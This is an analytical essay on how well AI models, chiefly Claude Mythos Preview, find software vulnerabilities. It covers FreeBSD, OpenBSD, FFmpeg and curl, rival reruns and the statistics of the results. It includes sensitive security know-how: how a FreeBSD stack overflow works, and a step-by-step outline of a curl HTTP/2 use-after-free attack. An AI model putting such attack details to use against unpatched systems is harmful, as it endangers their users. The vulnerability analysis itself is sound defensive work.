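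Anthropic has better evidence here that others had already searched the code. PiunikaWeb (2026) repeats the company's figure that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. The figure also suggests why fuzzers missed the bug. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them. The thousandth slice in a frame runs the same code as the tenth, so such a fuzzer has no feedback steering it toward a frame with 65,536 slices. Someone reading the code only has to notice that the counter can outgrow the table and that the table's largest value is already taken. Mismatched integer sizes are a standard thing to look for in C.

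Like the CGIF bug that Opus 4.6 found, the FFmpeg bug is therefore very hard for a fuzzer to find but only moderately hard for someone who reads the right lines. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and every human reviewer missed it, and that this "points to the qualitative difference that advanced language models provide". The bug does show a difference from fuzzers, but the claim is much weaker for human reviewers, because the team doesn't say how many people had read that function since 2010 or what they were looking for. Merritt Baer, a security executive, told VentureBeat (2026) that companies which claim to have scanned everything have really "exhaustively scanned for what our tools know how to see".

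Anthropic does not rate this vulnerability as critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and the team thinks it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending real, working patches, according to PiunikaWeb, and version 8.1 fixed three of the bugs the model found. The thanks are good evidence that the reports were genuine and useful, but they don't show how hard the bugs were to find.

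Google's Big Sleep, an agent from the company's Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had already found a bug that fuzzers missed. In October 2024 it found a memory bug in SQLite, a widely used database library famous for its testing, by starting from recent changes to the code and looking for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the bug before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then tried to find it again by fuzzing, but 150 hours of processor time did not turn it up. They also found that the usual public fuzzing setup for SQLite left out the extension containing the bug, so those fuzzers could not have found it.

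### What the searches cost

The OpenBSD campaign's thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each on average. Carlini and colleagues say that the successful run's cost of under $50 makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Even $20,000 is a loose estimate of what it costs to find a bug like this one. If the thousand runs were equal and independent attempts, and exactly one succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about one in 40,000 to one in 180. At $20 per run, the expected cost of finding the bug again could be anywhere from about $3,600 to $800,000. The runs were not equal, however, since each began from a different file. Searching only the TCP code would presumably have cost much less, but someone would have had to know to look there.

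The campaign also produced several dozen other findings in OpenBSD, most of which Anthropic has not described. If there were about forty, they cost around $500 each, which would be very cheap for vulnerabilities but less remarkable for ordinary bugs.

Over several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000 in total, Claude Mythos Preview found further vulnerabilities in FFmpeg's code for H.264 and two newer video formats, H.265 and AV1.

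Anthropic reports no baseline for either campaign in which a human auditor, a fuzzer or an older model searched the same code on the same budget. For $20,000, Anthropic could perhaps have hired a good auditor for a few weeks. If that auditor had found similar bugs, the campaign would show that the model is convenient and easy to copy, but not that it can find bugs people can't. The closest human comparison is Carlini's remark, which VentureBeat quotes from the launch briefing, that he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life combined. This is striking testimony about speed from someone with experience in the field, but it is weaker evidence that the bugs were hard to find. AISLE has since reported that a small open model could recover the core of the OpenBSD analysis once it had the relevant code.

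Anthropic also picked the examples. The SACK bug was the best result of a thousand runs on one operating system, and the team chose it for its post as "particularly interesting". Raúl Cuza suspected that Anthropic chose OpenBSD for publicity. In *BSD’s Cannot Ignore LLMs* (Cuza, 2026), sent to a mailing list for BSD users the day after the announcement, he says that Anthropic targeted the system for the "resale value" of a vulnerability in software known for its security. He calls the post effectively an advertisement, but he also urges BSD developers to take the threat seriously. The threat may be real even if the post is an advertisement, but a company that searches many programs and publishes its best finds from the most respected ones can make any reasonably capable model look formidable.

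### Three models on the same code

Anthropic compared three models on the same roughly 7,000 entry points, which avoids most of these problems. The code came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's public continuous fuzzing programme. Anthropic graded the crashes from tier 1 (the mildest) to tier 5 (full control of the program).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
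| Opus 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

The older models' totals in the first column are correct only if the 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1 exclude the 100 or so at tier 2. If so, Mythos Preview caused a low-tier crash at 8.5% of the entry points, compared with just under 4% for each of the older models.

This is stronger evidence than the OpenBSD bug, even though none of the crashes is famous. The number of attempts is known, failures are included, and nobody chose the best results afterwards. More importantly, the comparison does not depend on the claim that audits leave only hard bugs behind. All three models faced roughly the same mix of easy and hard bugs, so differences in their scores reflect differences in the models and in how the team ran them. Before Mythos Preview was tested, developers may have fixed some of the bugs the older models found,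 but that would have made its task harder.

The gap at tier 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good at reaching that tier, the probability that all ten tier 5 crashes came from Mythos Preview would be about one in a thousand.

The counts still do not measure the number of vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz tests a project through small programs called harnesses, which feed input directly into some part of the code. Carlini said on the podcast that in his earlier work with these harnesses, a model often found crashes that no input to the real program could cause. Some harnesses had bugs themselves, which the model reported repeatedly. Certain harnesses for JavaScript engines let it break out of the test and crash the surrounding program. Such false finds would inflate every model's score, possibly the best model's most, since finding a flaw in a harness also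 takes some skill.

The benchmark is also internal. Anthropic has not published the list of targets or how much computation each model used per attempt, so nobody outside the company can repeat it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that the press has turned Mythos Preview's superiority at finding vulnerabilities into common wisdom, and says this is "just not true". He gives no measurements there to support that. His objection that Anthropic withholds details and asks for trust is stronger. But a comparison on 7,000 entry points, even an unpublished one, deserves more weight than an unsupported denial.

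### Thousands of findings, few details

Anthropic claimed in its launch announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical. The claim was based on 198 reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if these rates held for the remaining findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The 198 reports were probably not typical, because the team sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first.

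The rates did not entirely hold. In May, Anthropic reported that the model had found an estimated 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. Precision was very good, with 90.6% valid, but the reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. They downgraded almost a third of the valid reports, which is hard to reconcile with the 89% exact agreement in April. Anthropic lowered its projection to nearly 3,900 such vulnerabilities. The claim of "thousands" therefore still holds, provided that the remaining 4,450 reports are about as good as those already reviewed.

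"Valid" is also a broad category. According to the glossary on Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings, true positives include duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix. If the May figures follow the same rule, the 90.6% may include bugs that were already known or that maintainers didn't consider worth fixing.

The dashboard now links to some full reports, which vary in quality. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a bug that makes the program read a single byte before the start of a buffer. The model rated it critical, and the outside firm rated it medium. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* concerns an audio decoder and states that no root-cause analysis is available. It credits Claude with the discovery but adds that "three separate fuzzing runs" reproduced the bug. It is unclear whether those runs used ordinary fuzzers or copies of the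 model working through a fuzzing harness. If they used ordinary fuzzers, this bug is poor evidence that the model finds bugs that fuzzers can't. Two reports are far too few to judge the rest by.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for vulnerabilities it could not yet describe. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the string, and Anthropic can't later substitute a different document that gives the same string. The post lists fifteen hashes, covering browser exploits, flaws in cryptography libraries and a way past a phone's lock screen, among others. They prove that Anthropic had fifteen particular files on 7 April, but the team acknowledges in a footnote that the files "could be empty", since the hashes prove nothing about their contents.

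Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the vulnerability to the software's maintainers. On 17 July the post still showed only the hashes. The deadline had not passed for any vulnerability reported since early March, but outsiders still had no documents to check. One of the hashes covers a flaw in how a cryptography library checks certificates, which became public on the morning of the announcement. It was probably the critical flaw in the Botan library that VentureBeat says was disclosed that day. Three months later, Anthropic had not replaced even this hash with the promised report.

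Maintainers' fixes are a better check, because a maintainer who fixes a bug has at least accepted that it exists. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* lists the dashboard's May figures as 1,596 reports sent to 281 projects and 97 patches. Schneier found it weird that maintainers had patched so few. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of fixed findings had risen to 202 by September, but only 9.8% of all findings had reached a maintainer.

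Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck, which would explain why most findings had not been sent. That bottleneck does not explain why only 6% of the reports that maintainers had received by May had led to a patch. The maintainers were most likely overloaded, since many of the reports were recent and maintainers were also receiving more security reports than usual from other sources.

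## The FreeBSD bug and the reruns with other models

Anthropic's April post explains three newly discovered bugs in full. The one in FreeBSD (CVE-2026-4747) is a simple mistake. FreeBSD's network file server (NFS), which runs inside the kernel, copies data from the network without checking that it fits. The bug had been there for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues describe the vulnerability and its exploit as "relatively straightforward to explain".

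### A missing length check

NFS servers can use a protocol called RPCSEC_GSS to check who sent a request. Each request carries a credential, and the server verifies a signature that covers the credential. FreeBSD first rebuilds the start of the request in a 128-byte buffer on the stack, the region of memory where a running function keeps its data and the address it will return to. Fixed fields fill 32 bytes, which leaves 96 for the credential. The code copies the whole credential into that space without checking that it fits. An earlier step rejects only credentials longer than 400 bytes, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer.

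This is the standard introductory example of a memory bug. The function is under 60 lines, and a reader needs very little context from outside it to see that the check is missing.

The bug's simplicity worried Carlini. In his email to FreeBSD's developers, included in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, he says he is "like 99% sure" but somewhat uneasy, because "this feels like something that would have been caught". His reasoning, as in the April post, was that a long history of audits made an easy bug unlikely, and in this case it was misleading.

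MIT (2007) warned of a similar bug, a stack overflow in its own RPCSEC_GSS code, the year before FreeBSD added the faulty function. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), claims that both programs descend from the same University of Michigan code and that Claude merely retrieved the old fix from its training data. The blogger offers no evidence of retrieval. But if the two programs share an origin, anyone who compared them after 2008 could have found the bug. A shared origin would also weaken Anthropic's reason for testing models on zero-days, because a zero-day can closely resemble a known vulnerability in the model's training data.

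One easy bug is consistent with the claim that "almost all" trivial bugs have gone from audited code, but it is a clear exception to "almost by definition". It probably survived because few people looked at the code. Only kernels that have loaded an optional module, kgssapi, are vulnerable, so the code presumably had fewer users and testers than the rest of the file server. (Anthropic's description of the victims as anyone "running NFS" is too broad for the same reason.) The find is good evidence that Claude covered code that others had skipped, but poor evidence that it can notice bugs that other readers miss.

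Anthropic's best defence is that it never offered this bug as an example of one that is hard to find. The bug appears in the post's section on exploits, and flyingpenguin relays emails in which Carlini makes the same distinction. It is stronger evidence about exploits, because Mythos Preview wrote a working attack with no human help after the initial request, whereas Opus 4.6 needed guidance from an outside security company to do the same. Even so, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that none of the defences that normally stop a stack overflow applied to this code.

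### Credit and dates

FreeBSD (2026) announced and fixed the bug on 26 March 2026, crediting "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" without naming a version of Claude. According to Anthropic, Carlini reported it on 19 March and the patch came out on 25 March. Time zones probably explain the one-day difference, since the fixes went in shortly after 1 a.m. UTC.

Anthropic's record also names only "Claude", so the attribution to Mythos Preview depends on the April post and Carlini's emails to flyingpenguin. Outsiders cannot check the attribution, but there is no particular reason to doubt it, since naming the model in March would have revealed an unannounced product.

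FreeBSD's advisory is inconsistent about whether an attacker had to be authenticated. According to its problem description, the attack requires no authentication, but its impact section refers to an authenticated user. markj (2026) writes in *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the fix, that an unauthenticated user could run code remotely, which agrees with Carlini's report.

### Eight models and one function

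AISLE published its first rerun within two days of Anthropic's announcement. Fort gave the faulty FreeBSD function by itself to eight models, most of them small or cheap. Fort explained in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that a credential's length comes from the incoming packet. Each model received a single request and had no tools.

All eight models reported the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) at a time. It costs $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

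The OpenBSD bug was much harder for the models. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model (one anybody can download and run), recovered the full chain from the missing check through the wrapping sequence numbers to the null pointer. Kimi K2 came close. Most of the others missed the wraparound, and Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD bug critical, rated the OpenBSD code robust. Fort takes this as evidence that security ability is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. The result also supports Anthropic on this bug, because it stayed hard for most of these models even after someone had pointed them to the right function.

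Chase Brower, a reader, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each three times on both versions. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three of the models flagged both versions in every run, so their answers did not depend on whether the code included the length check.

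Across these runs, the models were only 1.5 times as likely to report a vulnerability in the faulty function as in the repaired one. If one function in a thousand were vulnerable, such a report would raise the probability that a given function is vulnerable only to about 1 in 667. The rate of false reports may well be lower for ordinary functions, since a repaired function still looks very much like a vulnerable one. But the score of eight out of eight is far less impressive if the models would mostly have reported a vulnerability in safe code too.

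### Tests with less help

*You Dont Need Mythos*, a paper from another security company, Xint, objects that Fort tested a narrow and relatively easy step, whereas Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of kernel files. Later tests gave the models less help.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs of each of five models, first on the whole source file and then on the single function, with a simple prompt to find the vulnerability. On whole files, no model fully identified either bug. GPT-5.4 had two partial hits on FreeBSD. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven runs, but only after naming a different bug, and it missed the OpenBSD bug all eight times. Semgrep describes this approach as Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's agents could also run the program and test their guesses, and Semgrep mentions no such tools.

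The models came closer when they saw only the relevant function. Three of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD function identified all three parts of the bug and concluded that the code was vulnerable. The part the others missed was nearly always the wraparound, as in Fort's test.

Semgrep's FreeBSD scores are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored a partial hit in all eight runs because they described a "bypass" involving length rounding rather than the 304-byte overflow. Only the repaired version of the code has a length check to bypass, and Semgrep does not state whether it used that version or the vulnerable one. If it used the repaired version by mistake, those partial hits were false reports.

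In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divides the file into chunks. A separate agent then examines each chunk and can open any other file in the project to check possible bugs. The faulty FreeBSD function was chunk 30 of 42. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found that bug in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg bug.

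AISLE's second attempt used nano-analyzer, a scanner that gives a cheap model every file in turn. According to Fort's *System Over Model*, the model writes a short security briefing on the file, uses it to look for bugs, and then reviews each suspected bug several times. It can search the rest of the code for particular text but cannot run anything. On the one file that contained the FreeBSD bug, GPT-5.4-nano found it in two of three runs, and six models together found it in 13 of 18. In 18 runs on the repaired file, they wrongly reported the bug only once.

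Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own review. The team examined the 30 to 40 reports the scanner ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants, and some were real bugs. Fort does not report whether this scan would have placed CVE-2026-4747 among them.

The independent researcher clearbluejar came closer to testing that in *System Over Model, Tested*, running the same scanner with two open-weight models on the roughly 50 files of the surrounding subsystem. Neither full run reported the bug. Gemma 4 31B described a length check that does not exist and dismissed the overflow. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the bug as a possibility, but its three reviews rated the finding uncertain, valid and uncertain, so the scanner discarded it.

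| Test | What the model received | Runs | FreeBSD bug | OpenBSD bug | False reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with hints | 8 models, once each | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 in full | 12 of 18 runs on repaired FreeBSD code | Not stated |
| Semgrep, function | One function | 5 models, 8 times each | None in full, at least 22 partial | 3 of 40 in full | Not counted | Not stated |
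| Semgrep, file | One whole file | 5 models, 8 times each | None in full, 2 partial | None in full, 1 partial | Not counted | Not stated |
| Vidoc Security | One file in chunks, with access to the project | 2 models, 3 times each | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | Not stated | Under $30 per file |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | One whole file | 6 models, 3 times each | 13 of 18 | Not reported | 1 of 18 runs on repaired code | Under $100, including both kernel scans |
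| clearbluejar | About 50 files | 2 models, once each | 0 of 2 | Not tested | 29 of 30 reports from Gemma | About $12 for all the work |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much code a model had to consider at once. Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD bug in Semgrep's whole-file test, described it fully in one of eight runs when it saw only the function, and found it every time in Vidoc's workflow. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the scaffold, the scoring or luck. Vidoc's scoring may well have been more generous, because it accepted any answer that reached the same core vulnerability or an equivalent root cause, while Semgrep required the answer to include three specific parts.

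Luck also affects the results, because most of these tests consist of very few runs. Three hits in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 29%, and three misses with a rate as high as 71%. Gemma missed the overflow in clearbluejar's first run, but found it 17 times out of 17 when clearbluejar ran it again on the faulty file alone. Anyone who had stopped after the first run would have concluded that Gemma couldn't find the bug.

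Anthropic has published even less about its own model. For the FreeBSD campaign, it reports one success after several hours and hundreds of files, but no success rate, cost or number of false reports. The reruns can therefore show that other models recognise the bug, but not how far Mythos Preview is ahead of them.

Semgrep and Vidoc, like Anthropic and AISLE, have products to sell. AISLE announced in October 2026 that it was joining the model developer Cohere. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and found that a model does better when conventional analysis first picks out suspicious code, a result it calls "not unwelcome". Vidoc's post ends by recommending Vidoc. clearbluejar also sells a course on building such scanners, but the published negative results and code make that account easier to trust.

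### Recognising a bug and locating it

Fort's first test measured only whether models could recognise a bug in code that someone had already picked out, not whether they could locate that code among thousands of other pieces. He replies that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search, as Anthropic's does by ranking files. If the model is cheap enough, the scaffold can skip the ranking and submit all the code to it.

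This reply is sound but incomplete. If a program divides into 10,000 functions and the model examines each one, the model will reach the faulty function without any skill in deciding where to look. But it must also reject nearly all the others. Semgrep objects that rediscovering a bug means little unless we know how many false reports came with it, and that number grows with the amount of code scanned.

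Suppose a scanner recognises every vulnerable function and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a program with 10,000 functions, it produces about 100 false reports. About half of its reports are real if 100 of the functions are vulnerable, but only 1 in 101 is real if earlier audits have left one vulnerable function. Heavily audited code can therefore be a demanding test even when the remaining bug is easy to recognise, because it tests how rarely a model flags safe code. A successful find is evidence of a low false-positive rate only if the developer also publishes the false reports.

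The rerun by clearbluejar shows how quickly false reports accumulate. Gemma's full run on 50 files began with 157 suspected bugs, and 30 remained after review. clearbluejar checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, an unrelated bug that can make the kernel lock up, for a precision of about 3%. At the same number of reports per file, a scan of all 35,000 kernel files would produce around 21,000 reports. AISLE's scan produced hundreds, probably because it used a different model and because much of the kernel is less exposed to attackers than its network code.

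A better scaffold can also help with this problem. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the repaired function every time in Fort's first test, but never in nano-analyzer, which made it review its own reports. However, with nano-analyzer it missed the real bug in one of three runs. Another stage, in which the model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw, cut Gemma's 30 reports to five. The full run had not reported the FreeBSD bug, so the researcher fed it to this stage separately, and the stage kept it all five times. It is unclear whether the one real defect among the 30 reports was among the five kept.

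The most convincing filter is a working exploit, or at least a crash, because the result does not depend on anyone's judgement of the code. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the FreeBSD bug from the source code alone, expecting the usual defences to block an attack, but those defences did not stop Mythos Preview's exploit. Semgrep also recommends confirming reports with exploits, but warns that a model will then discard real bugs it cannot exploit. Skill at writing exploits therefore helps with finding bugs as well as attacking systems, and none of the reruns tested it on a running system. Fort asked the small models to discuss possible attacks, and they reasoned fluently about why FreeBSD's defences would fail, but they did not have to produce a working exploit.

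Cost comparisons need the same care. Fort compares the token prices of small models with the tens of thousands of dollars Anthropic spent on its campaigns, but those campaigns produced many other findings. His own figure of under $100 covers the charges for using the models but not the time his team spent reviewing reports and building reproductions. At Vidoc's ceiling of $30 per file, a thousand files could cost up to $30,000, while Anthropic's thousand OpenBSD runs cost under $20,000.

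### What one search leaves behind

AISLE later found vulnerabilities in FreeBSD that Anthropic had not reported. AISLE says its main system found three on 13 April, six days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The most serious was in dhclient, the program that obtains a computer's network address, and let another machine on the local network run commands on the victim. AISLE traces it to code that FreeBSD imported from OpenBSD in 2005. FreeBSD (2026) credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with finding it, and a separate FreeBSD advisory, also dated 29 April, credits him with finding a memory bug in the same program. The third vulnerability was in ping6, a tool for testing network connections.

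AISLE concludes that Mythos Preview "missed quite a bit", but this goes further than the evidence. Anthropic describes a search of kernel files, and dhclient and ping6 run outside the kernel, so the model was not asked to examine them and cannot have overlooked their bugs.

Bugs from the nano-analyzer scan are a closer match, since they are in the kernel. Two were in the same subsystem as CVE-2026-4747. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed one of them, which had been corrected in other code in 2017 but not in this code. Another was a memory bug in networking code that appeared to be 26 years old, although FreeBSD's security team had not yet settled its severity. Six models found this bug in 17 of 19 runs when Fort gave them the affected file. It seems to be another old bug that is easy to recognise.

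Even these may not be bugs that Mythos Preview looked at and missed. It searched "hundreds" of files, only a few per cent of the 35,000 that Fort scanned, though it had presumably put the most promising ones first. Anthropic's filter also discards minor problems, and in April the company was still reporting more FreeBSD vulnerabilities that it could not describe. It is safer to conclude that one publicised campaign did not find every bug in the kernel, and that some of those it left were easy to find.

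The comparison in Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* is even weaker. He counts eight FreeBSD security advisories in April 2026, three from Carlini using Claude and three from AISLE, and calls it a match. FreeBSD announced CVE-2026-4747 on 26 March, so his count leaves out the bug that made the comparison interesting. Starting a week earlier would put Anthropic ahead by at least one, though neither count measures recall.

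AISLE's record on OpenSSL is more impressive, and most of it predates Mythos Preview. Fort reports 15 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, including all 12 that were fixed in a single security release. Some were more than 25 years old, and one had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. OpenSSL is among the most closely examined programs, so this is good evidence that earlier models in a specialised scaffold could already find bugs that long searches had missed. The 12 bugs were not necessarily all the bugs in OpenSSL, and AISLE has reported more since.

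The same record shows the limits of cheap models. When Fort ran nano-analyzer against these OpenSSL vulnerabilities, it reliably detected only a handful, and some went undetected by every model he tried. For his published comparison, he chose the vulnerability that the scanner caught most consistently. GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, but GPT-5.4-nano found it in only one of three. A stronger model therefore still helps within the same scaffold, and the small models' success on FreeBSD is due in good part to how easy that bug was.

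## curl, scanned again and again

From autumn 2025 to November 2026, at least five AI tools searched curl's code, some of them repeatedly, and the same small group of maintainers judged the results. Claude Mythos Preview's scan in May 2026, which found almost nothing, came in the middle of this sequence, and the later scans make its result look quite different.

### The scans before Mythos Preview

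The first large batch came from AISLE and another company, ZeroPath. In *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, one of his weekly emails, Stenberg wrote that curl's maintainers had worked through 809 possible issues from the two companies' tools. About 15% were real problems, and the maintainers fixed them. He thought they had "mostly done all the easy fixes now" and saw diminishing returns.

By May 2026, however, he estimated that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had together led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. Since 15% of 809 is about 120, the tools must have led to roughly another hundred fixes, perhaps more, after the easy fixes seemed mostly done.

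### One confirmed vulnerability

Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract and waited for weeks but never got access. Someone who already had it offered to scan curl and send him a report, and he accepted.

The scan began on 6 May and covered about 178,000 lines of code. Its report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the remaining three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives.

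Stenberg dismissed the excitement as "primarily marketing" and noted that every earlier AI tool had led to more fixes than Mythos Preview. He called this "only natural", because the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

With that remark, he concedes much of what his critics would say about the order of the scans. A count of fixes favours whichever tool goes first. If three equally good tools search a program in turn, each finding half of the remaining bugs, and together they lead to 250 fixes, then the program started with about 286 bugs and 36 are left. A fourth, equally good tool would find 18 of them, close to the number Mythos Preview reported. Even a perfect tool would find only 36, far fewer than the 143 that the first tool found.

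Later searchers have fewer easy bugs left to find, but they also have more hints from past fixes and vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who study each newly published fix and look for similar mistakes nearby. The Mythos Preview scan similarly used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants.

Stenberg partly rejects the other common defence, that curl is an atypical target. In *The pressure* (2026), posted on 26 May, he complains that "countless people" responded to his account of the scan by calling curl one of the most scrutinised programs. He agrees that this may be true but says curl still has security problems.

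Critics also pointed out that the curl team had not run the scan itself, as the blog post *on curl and mythos* (2026) stresses. Who ran it matters much less than how hard the model searched, which is unknown. When *[Daniel's week] July 3, 2026* announced that the full report of 35 findings was public, Stenberg said he could not describe the process or the prompts. According to the report, copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session checked every candidate against the source code. The methodology note that Stenberg quotes does not mention running curl to test suspected bugs, which Anthropic's own agents do. Anthropic's OpenBSD campaign took a thousand runs, and the curl scan may have taken far fewer.

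*mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (bagder, 2026), which Stenberg posted under his GitHub username, opens by arguing that finding anything in the most-used parts of curl "is unlikely" because people and tools have searched the code so thoroughly. The scan found no problems in those parts. There may have been none, but the scan may also have searched them less thoroughly because it started from that assumption.

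### What was still in the code

Two weeks after Stenberg's post about Mythos Preview, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a project record. Stenberg reported thirteen in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* and wrote that "basically all of them" had involved AI to some extent. A week later there were eighteen.

One of the eighteen came from an engineer at the security consultancy Trail of Bits, who had spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg presumes in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that the engineer used OpenAI's models. The week produced 22 issues, of which curl confirmed one as a vulnerability. The Mythos Preview scan also led to one confirmed vulnerability, so its result looks fairly ordinary for a single search of curl that spring.

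| curl release | Vulnerabilities published | Finders, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0, 24 June | 18 | AISLE 6; another organisation 3; researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, 1 each |
| 8.22.0, 2 September | 10, including one in the companion tool wcurl | AISLE 6 |
| 8.23.0, October | 24 | AISLE 18; Anthropic's OSS Scanner at least 1, rated high |

The June credits come from *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl, Including the Oldest Issue Ever Reported* (AISLE, 2026). A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AISLE has an interest in the comparison, but curl's advisories name the reporters, so anyone can check the count.

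The June release is the most useful for judging the May scan. curl publishes vulnerabilities in code it has already released, so all eighteen vulnerabilities fixed in June should have been in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the scan. Unless a few were fixed during that week, the code Mythos Preview scanned contained all eighteen, and it found one. Its recall for what curl calls vulnerabilities was therefore at most about 6%, and probably lower, since later releases fixed more old ones.

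Some of the bugs it missed were in areas that its report lists as covered. One is connection reuse, where libcurl (the library inside curl) keeps a connection open for the next transfer. AISLE found that libcurl could reuse a connection even after the application had changed the certificate or private key that identified it to the server, so the second transfer would go out under the old identity. This bug dates from March 2001 and was the oldest vulnerability yet reported in curl. The report also stated that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the June release fixed several.

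These results undermine the idea that curl was nearly free of findable bugs in May. They also weaken the explanation that Mythos Preview's result came from searching too late. The worked example left only 36 bugs for the fourth tool, but later searchers found many more, so the earlier tools had probably caught far less than half of the bugs. Mythos Preview had fewer easy bugs to find than those tools did, but many bugs remained. Limited effort is a better explanation, because outsiders don't know how much effort went into the search.

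### Zero, then twenty-nine

Stenberg's team stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July to rest. When it reopened on 3 August, it did not get the flood of reports it had feared. Stenberg counted seven in the first week and confirmed one of them, according to his email of 8 August in *[Daniel's week]*, August 2026. He confirmed none the following week.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that three vulnerabilities were pending, that Mythos Preview "says it can't find any more", and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system on curl and filed 29 reports, and Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reproduces these posts. Within days, curl's maintainers accepted six of the reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. AISLE says they judged only one of the 29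 to be a false positive.

Fort argues that this is an unusually clean comparison because Stenberg published the zero result before AISLE's result existed. That is a strength, since AISLE couldn't have chosen the baseline afterwards. But AISLE chose when to run its system, and it would have had little reason to publicise an empty result. The zero result also came from tools that had already scanned curl, and the project had dealt with all 35 findings from May, so a repeat scan with a similar method would be expected to find little.

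AISLE had also searched curl several times before, which makes its result harder to dismiss. Its system found five vulnerabilities in autumn 2025, six more by June 2026, six in August and then 18 in an audit that Stenberg requested. If AISLE had repeated the same search, it should have found fewer each time. AISLE credits the rise to product improvements in late summer, but its engineers' work may explain part of it. Stenberg writes that "multiple engineers" at the company spent a lot of time and energy on curl, and he praises the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings.

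The six-to-zero score is therefore good evidence that AISLE's people and system together could find bugs that these scans had missed, but it doesn't show which underlying model is better. A fairer test would give every tool the same old version of the code and the same budget. Anyone could run such a test today, because the May report gives the exact version scanned and at least eighteen vulnerabilities in that version are now public. However, a newer model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training.

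### A severe bug and another 45 reports

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a high-severity vulnerability in curl that she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects. Until then, defenders of curl could say that AI tools were finding only minor problems. Stenberg had noted in May that the project's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. He calls Tong's discovery one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

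The bug affects uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that runs several transfers over one connection. libcurl keeps the state of each transfer in a block of memory called a handle. An attack would go as follows:

1. A malicious server pauses an upload, sends part of a response and then cancels the transfer without closing the connection.
2. libcurl ends the transfer but leaves behind a pointer to its handle.
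3. The application frees the handle, as it should, and starts shutting down libcurl.
4. During the shutdown, libcurl follows the old pointer and downloads data from the server into the memory that the handle used to occupy.
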